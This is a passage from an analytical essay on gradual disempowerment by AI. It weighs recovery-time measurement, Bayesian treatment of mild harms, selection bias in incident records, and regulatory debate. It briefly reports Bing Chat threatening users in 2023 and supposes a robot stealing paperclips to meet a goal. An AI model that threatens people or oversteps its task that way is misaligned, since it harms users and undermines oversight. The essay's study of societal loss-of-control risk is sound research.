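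The same bias could affect research on AI. If researchers studied only firms that could no longer manage without AI, they might well find that recovery had slowed beforehand. To know whether the slowing was a useful signal, they would also need records from firms that had relied on AI just as heavily but could still manage without it.

Boettiger and Hastings' *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) shows that common indicators can also have severe error rates, even under favourable assumptions. Results from real systems are mixed. The lake experiment succeeded, but O'Brien, Deb and colleagues' *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023) found the signals to be of limited use in lakes more generally. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of financial crashes, found that variability rose before the crashes but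 recovery did not slow. Financial markets may be a better guide than yeast to how a human society behaves, because people in markets and societies can anticipate trouble and act on it.

Recovery can also slow for reasons unrelated to a threshold. A firm might take longer to replace its AI with staff because unemployment is low. Slower recovery is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a threshold is near. There could also be a threshold even when recovery is fast.

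### When every local recovery succeeds

Before the 1980s, Caribbean coral reefs repeatedly recovered from tropical storms, and people considered them highly resilient. Then a disease killed sea urchins across the region, and the reefs collapsed on a large scale. *Anticipating critical transitions* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) uses this case to argue that repeated local recovery can give a false impression of resilience. In a well-connected system, healthy parts repair damaged ones until too many are damaged at once. Systems whose parts are similar and closely connected tend to resist change for longer and then shift together, while systems with more varied and loosely connected parts tend to change gradually.

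Ford's recovery was partly a repair of this kind, because some of its new engineers came from suppliers. Many similar recoveries would show that firms could still help one another, but not how much spare expertise they had left between them.

How long each repair takes might reveal more. Van de Leemput, Dakos and colleagues (2017), in *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances*, simulated landscapes in which harvesting gradually pushed plants towards collapse. At each level of harvesting, they cleared 1% of the landscape and timed its regrowth. The cleared area took longer to recover as the whole landscape approached collapse, so they could learn about the whole from a test on a small part. They consider timing recovery directly more reliable than looking for slowing in ordinary fluctuations.

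However, recovery times varied widely where growing conditions differed from place to place, and the trend was clear only in the average of many tests. We therefore can't tell from the Commonwealth Bank's few weeks and Ford's three years whether recovery from AI is slowing, especially as the two firms needed very different kinds of staff. A useful comparison would time the same kind of reversal at many similar firms, year after year.

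Such tests need care because, in the simulations, clearing a larger area could itself set off the collapse of the whole landscape. Removing AI from one hospital ward for a week would be a reasonable test, but removing it from every hospital in a country at once could cause the harm the test was meant to prevent.

### Indicators of human influence

Skill and delegation are only part of what people could lose. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of human influence across society:

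| Area | What to track |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of income, and AI's share as a separate category; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes; how much AI systems spend without supervision; how wealth divides between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people |
| Culture | How much widely consumed content comes mainly from people; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; how ideas spread as AI use grows |
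| Politics | The complexity of legislation; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces; how well democratic processes still affect outcomes |

They also suggest tracking links between these areas, such as AI's role in lobbying, and looking for early signs of harmful feedback loops. They concede that measurement is hard because there is often no outside standard for how well a social system serves people.

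Some of these indicators are easier to interpret than others. Laws can become more complex because governments do more, not because AI drafted them. When an executive approves an AI's recommendation after reading a one-page summary, it may be unclear who "mainly" made the decision. Supervised and unsupervised spending would be easier to separate, at least in firms that record who authorised each payment.

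Most of the indicators measure the influence people have now, which Sienicki and Sienicki call *H*. They are less informative about *Q*, the chance that people will keep or regain that influence. Two parliaments might each use AI for 60% of their drafting, while only one still has staff who could do the work without it. To tell them apart, someone could ask both to draft a bill without AI once a year, and record how long it took and how many errors outside lawyers found.

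Fujimoto and Benz (2026) warn in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that people may not detect subtle losses of control until they have already ceded authority. They suggest that longitudinal studies, which follow the same subjects over time, or methods similar to time-series forecasting might reveal the loss earlier. In one of their examples, a country might come to depend entirely on an AI system that monitors hospital reports and wastewater for signs of an outbreak. The country could have a team of experts analyse some of the same data without the AI's conclusions, and track whether the team was getting slower or missing more signs.

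### Tests that would time recovery

Scheduled work without AI could serve as both practice and measurement. Park and colleagues recommend it as practice, giving one day in five as an example. But staff who regularly work without AI keep up the skill being tested, so they would look more capable than colleagues who always use it. An employer could avoid this by randomly choosing a different small group for each test and leaving everyone else's routine unchanged.

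The tests would need roughly 800 colonoscopies before the change and 800 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection as big as the one in Poland. Measuring how long recovery takes would require similar numbers in each of several successive periods. A single clinic could rarely manage that, but a national screening programme might.

Researchers would also have to keep testing long enough after withdrawing the AI to tell slow recovery from no recovery. In Park and colleagues' skill equation, someone who stops delegating with a skill of 0.5 reaches 0.62 after ten time steps, but someone who starts from 0.1 reaches only 0.16, because people with little skill learn slowly at first. If the study ended there, the second person might seem permanently stuck, but the same equation has them reaching 0.5 after about 42 steps. Repeating the study with new groups every year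 or two would show whether recovery times were getting longer as AI improved.

Firms could also record how hard it is to switch back. They should include the wages they have to offer, the number of qualified applicants, how long it takes to restore the old quality of work, and whether the new staff came from a competitor, since firms could not all recover that way at once.

Arthur's model of competing technologies shows why prices could be informative before lock-in. At the start, persuading someone who naturally prefers A to choose B takes a payment of just over 2. The payment rises to just over 3 when A leads by 10 adopters, and to just over 4 when A leads by 20. In the version of the model where popularity adds no value, the payment doesn't rise. Before lock-in, the payment therefore distinguishes the two versions, which people's choices alone can't do.

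Several organisations already collect related data, including the US Bureau of Labor Statistics on workers' share of income, the Center for AI Safety and Epoch AI on how much work AI can do, and Anthropic on how people use its chatbot. None of these data show how long people take to recover when they lose access to AI, and no organisation seems to publish regular figures on that or on what firms pay to go back to working without it. AI companies could provide a small part of this information from their usage logs, which would show how quickly users take back tasks after delegating heavily, but not how well they then do them.

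## How much mild, reversible harms should change our estimate of the risk

Nobody regularly measures how long people take to recover from relying on AI, so estimates of the risk today have to rely largely on scattered cases like Ford's, in which the harm was mild and people reversed it. How much those cases should change the estimate depends on how likely we would be to see them if society were going to lose control for good, compared with if it were not. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. We learn almost nothing about whether a stranger is a spy from the fact that she owns a coat, because nearly everyone does.

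### A worked example

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that human influence will eventually lock in at a low level. Statisticians call this starting estimate a prior. Suppose the same person thinks that mild, reversed harms would be very common at this stage in any case, with a probability of 0.90 if lock-in is coming and 0.95 if it isn't. After seeing such harms, their estimate should be

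(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 19%.

The estimate hardly moves. Now suppose researchers found that recovery was getting steadily slower, and that this had a probability of 0.5 if lock-in is coming and only 0.1 if it isn't. Starting again from 20%, the estimate would rise to

(0.20 × 0.5) / (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.1) ≈ 56%.

Mild harms should change our estimate of the risk less than slower recovery should, because they are about equally likely in both futures. Slower recovery is five times as likely in one future as in the other.

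All of these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the starting estimate. The same finding of slower recovery would raise an estimate of 2% to only 9%, but an estimate of 50% to 83%. People can therefore agree on how strong a piece of evidence is and still disagree about the danger. But much of the dispute over today's harms is about the other inputs, especially how likely such a mild record would be if lock-in were coming.

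A long list of recoveries can still be weak evidence if they share a cause. If every recovery were independent and had the probabilities above, ten would lower the estimate from 20% to about 13%, and fifty would lower it to under 2%. But Ford, Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank recovered for much the same reason: people who could do the work were still available and worth paying. Once we know that, we should expect the fiftieth recovery whether or not society later loses control for good, so it should barely change the estimate.

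### Three readings of the same recoveries

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-developed case for reassurance. They expect AI to be as important as electricity and to spread about as slowly. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity made little visible difference to productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. If AI is delayed in the same way, people will have decades to notice what goes wrong and correct it.

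They also think that organisations correct mistakes as a normal part of adopting technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. Cruise took more risks than Waymo with self-driving cars, and it fell behind partly because it lost its licence. On this view, each recovery is a sign of resilience, and if society were losing the ability to correct itself, we should already be seeing failures that nobody could fix.

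Narayanan and Kapoor allow for an important exception in social media, where companies competed to make their feeds more reliant on algorithms and regulators were slow to respond. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, whereas people know which company to blame when a self-driving car crashes. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Gradual disempowerment looks more like social media, because it would involve no single event, like a crash, that people could investigate.

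The opposing view is that past recoveries relied on conditions that AI will remove, above all the availability of people who can do the work. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly. It also objects to giving risks low priority for being speculative or not yet immediate.

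The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that these successes helped people to neglect safety warnings. They worry that policymakers who look only at the harms observed so far could make the same mistake with AI.

Challenger also illustrates a middle view. Some of those nine missions came back with damaged seals in their booster rockets, and a failed seal later destroyed the shuttle. An engineer could have learned a lot from the damaged seals and little from the safe landings, but could not have predicted from either when a failure would come or how bad it would be. Field studies of AI may be similar. They can show that students learn less when they use a chatbot instead of practicing, or that users often approve of conversations that could mislead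 them. These findings are about mechanisms and incentives, and may still hold when AI is more capable, but we can't infer from them how large the effects will eventually be.

We can express the main disagreement by giving each of the three readings from the start of the debate its own invented probabilities, again with a prior of 20%.

| Reading | Chance of today's mild record if lock-in is coming | Chance if it isn't | New estimate |
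|---|---|---|---|
| Real reassurance | 0.50 | 0.95 | 12% |
| An uninformative calm | 0.95 | 0.95 | 20% |
| Early stages | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% |

Mild harms should raise the estimate, as the early-stages reading holds, only if a society that was not at risk of losing control would often have avoided them. That is hard to believe, because firms have always bought technology that disappointed them. The reassuring reading is right only if lock-in would show up early as failures that nobody can fix, which is also doubtful if lock-in happens mostly through delegation that works well. The most defensible view seems to be the middle one, that the lack of severe harms so far is almost no evidence either way and that we should look instead at how people respond to AI.

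Narayanan and Kapoor would object to estimating these probabilities at all. They argue that we can't estimate AI risk from past events, as an insurer does with car accidents, or work it out from known rules, as a poker player calculates odds. They are right that nobody can justify a prior of 20%, and the other probabilities are matters of judgement too. The arithmetic can show which judgement people disagree about, but it doesn't measure the danger.

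### Which harms get into the record

Suppose that 100 firms come to depend on AI in ways they would regret if they understood them. Thirty notice that quality has dropped and try to go back, and 27 succeed. The other 70 never notice a problem, so they never try. A researcher who studied every attempt to go back would find that 90% succeeded, although only 27 of the 100 firms have shown that they can recover. Some of the 70 could probably recover easily, but nobody knows how many.

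Quick recoveries also appear in the record first. If half of all recoveries take one year and half take ten, a survey of completed recoveries three years after the harms will include only the quick ones.

A gradual increase in dependence on AI may never appear in incident records. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, gets its cases from news reports and therefore reflects what journalists consider newsworthy. If a ministry slowly lost the staff who could question its software, there might be no single event for journalists to report.

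Companies also choose what to disclose. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. They also quote legal guidance that warns companies about putting safety concerns in writing, because an engineer's email about a design flaw could help the other side in a lawsuit. A firm has less to lose by describing a problem it has already solved, as Ford did after it topped the quality ranking.

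We observe only reports of firms recovering, and we would probably hear some of those in either future. This brings the two probabilities in the worked example closer together and makes the record less informative. It is not evidence that the unrecorded cases are worse.

Disasters that leave no survivors could produce a more extreme kind of selection. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that we underestimate how often such disasters happen if we rely on the historical record. For example, if asteroids killed everyone on 900 of 1,000 inhabited planets, the people on the other 100 would find no such disaster in their own history and might conclude that asteroids were harmless.

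*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, disputes that this biases our estimates. One reason for doubt is that survival is itself evidence. If asteroids usually killed everyone, people should be surprised to find themselves alive, so their survival is some reason to think such asteroids are rare.

We don't need to settle that argument here, because the anthropic shadow applies to gradual disempowerment only by analogy. People who had lost their influence would still be alive, and many could describe what had happened. Historians can also study countries and professions that lost control of their affairs. The closest parallel is that people who depend on AI might lose the expertise to recognise their dependence, or the jobs in which they would have reported it. That is an ordinary gap in the data, and researchers could fill much of it by choosing a sample of firms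 when they adopt AI and following all of them, whether or not they make the news.

### How the record could exaggerate the danger

Selection can also make AI look more harmful than it is. If people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot every day and one in a million goes horribly wrong, that is 100 horrible conversations a day. A newspaper could accurately report a different one every day, and its readers would still get a poor idea of what usually happens.

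Even real suffering in these conversations may have little to do with AI. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 of the Claude conversations they analysed. Many of those people were presumably already vulnerable before they started using Claude. To find out how much harm Claude did, researchers would need to know how similar people fared without it.

New technology also attracts unusual users. ChatGPT had 100 million users within about two months, but took roughly another year to reach 200 million. In a September 2025 guide to their essay, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the early surge to curious people trying something everyone was talking about. People who have just discovered a chatbot may trust it too much because they haven't yet caught it making mistakes. A study of their first few weeks could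 exaggerate long-term harm. It could also miss harm, since skills may take years to fade.

Some harms come from products released before they were ready. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that in testing, its predictions drew partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody could know at the time of a real prediction. A mistake like this can hurt patients badly, but developers can fix it. It is also poor evidence of gradual disempowerment, which would mostly involve AI that works.

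Forecasts of harm have a mixed record too. The guide notes that "AI psychosis", in which chatbots seem to encourage delusions, surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not yet happened. It also discusses a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, tried to predict the next five years. He was strikingly accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. This record should make people equally cautious about confident predictions that society will collapse and that nothing unexpected will go wrong.

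These biases don't simply cancel out, because they affect different things. Press coverage could exaggerate how often chatbots harm their users while missing how hard it would be for a whole profession to manage without AI, and correcting the first error wouldn't correct the second.

### If calm counts for nothing

Critics could object that the case for worrying about gradual disempowerment is unfalsifiable. If serious harms would confirm the danger, and mild harms are what we should expect before it arrives, nothing that happens could count as evidence against the case.

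This is a fair criticism of anyone who reasons that way, but the argument doesn't have to work like that. If slower recovery would raise our estimate, then looking carefully and not finding it must lower the estimate. With the numbers in the worked example, it would fall from 20% to

(0.20 × 0.5) / (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.9) ≈ 12%.

Before the search, there is an 18% chance that our estimate of the risk will end up at 56% and an 82% chance that it will end up at 12%, which averages to 20%. Anyone who expects future evidence to make them more worried, on average, should already be more worried.

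How much the estimate should fall depends on how good the search was, and it shouldn't fall at all if nobody looked. If researchers would have detected only half of real slowdowns, and their false alarms were also half as common, finding nothing would lower the estimate to about 16%.

People who make the argument therefore have to say in advance what would reassure them. Recovery times could hold steady through several generations of better AI. Employers could also keep people in important roles long after AI can do the work better and more cheaply, which would suggest that human influence doesn't depend so heavily on being needed. They also have to say when the missing conditions will have arrived. Otherwise, they could dismiss every reassuring result by saying that AI was not yet capable enough.

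Precautions make it harder to tell whether a warning was wrong. Jedlička points out that people act on their interpretation of a situation, so a false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. A correct warning can likewise lead people to prevent the harm it predicts. Suppose governments required every hospital to maintain its doctors' ability to work without AI, and the predicted harm didn't occur. That would be weaker evidence against the warning than if nobody had done anything, but it would still be good evidence that people can control the risk.

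People who find the record reassuring should face the same demand. Narayanan and Kapoor say their thesis is almost a tautology to those who share their worldview, and that news of a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it. But their original essay predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and these predictions can be tested.

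Neither prediction is easy to test. Narayanan and Kapoor admit it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as a persuader's limited patience. They also discuss an experiment in which an AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. They consider it a poor guide to whether AI could talk people into something dangerous, because people often give to charity willingly.

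Even a clear result would not directly show whether people are losing influence over society. Their remark that the speed at which people adopt AI for consequential tasks will be key to track is more relevant. They also concede in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better versions of themselves.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

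If today's harms are weak evidence about the larger risk, governments could wait until they know more. The main argument for waiting is that acting on a false alarm can do harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments need a stronger justification for restrictions based on harms they only anticipate. Their example is encryption software. The US government feared that criminals would use it, so it restricted exports and proposed giving itself a way to read private messages. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis for online banking and shopping.

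Casper and colleagues quote several others who favour a high standard of evidence, including the investor Martin Casado, who wants to keep to existing regulation until people understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. Waiting is reasonable if harms stay reversible in the meantime, but whether they will is the question in dispute, and conclusive evidence that they won't might come too late to be useful.

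Casper and colleagues add that the evidence won't necessarily appear on its own. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do (like a ban on a food ingredient), from process regulation, which governs how they do it and often produces information (like a nutrition label). They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay substantive regulation, but is also a good reason to introduce process regulation sooner. They list 15 process measures, including registering advanced AI systems, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

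Some calls for more evidence have been compared with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress it should not act without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that an industry can exploit a demand for evidence, but people can also make one in good faith, as the dispute over encryption suggests. The distinction between bans and labels is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

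One objection is that these measures would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already promised to take some of the most demanding ones, such as assessing their systems' risks. Another objection is that collecting information could lead to stricter rules later. They answer that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive, which is the point of evidence-based policy. That is mostly right, although policymakers could still draw the wrong conclusion from a record full of unusual cases.

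In February 2025, only the European Union, out of seven jurisdictions compared, required developers to monitor and report on how people used their systems after release. But these reports, like developers' usage logs, could not show how well people work without AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that produce evidence, including requirements to report harms, and they admit that governments have done little so far to improve resilience. People who disagree about what the mildness of harms so far implies about future risk can therefore support many of the same measurements.

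### What a panel of experts expected

Researchers sometimes ask experts for their judgement when direct evidence is scarce. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Each expert estimated how severe various harms would be by 2030, but only for risks they knew about.

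Loss of human agency was one of the 24 risks but not one of the five that the panel rated most severe. But the panel gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. It gave concentration of power, which is closely related to gradual disempowerment, an 18% chance without further precautions and an 11% chance with them.

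These figures are estimates of catastrophe, not lock-in. The survey counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to things like democracy. A loss of more than $100 billion would count even if the country recovered within a year, while a quiet, permanent loss of influence might not if it had done little damage by 2030 or had barely begun. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching these thresholds than a gradual social change.

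The probabilities may also be too high. Experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than other experts, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they defined catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths.

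We also shouldn't treat the survey as 272 independent pieces of evidence, because the experts read one another's reasons and had presumably all seen much the same record of mild harms. Their answers suggest that specialists don't find that record very reassuring, but don't establish whether the specialists are right.

Overreliance on AI ranked eighth out of 24 risks when all the experts chose the three that worried them most, but twentieth when those with relevant expertise rated severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find overreliance easy to think of, or that it worries them for reasons the severity scale doesn't capture. The scale measured how much damage each risk would do within five years, with no separate question about whether anyone could undo it.
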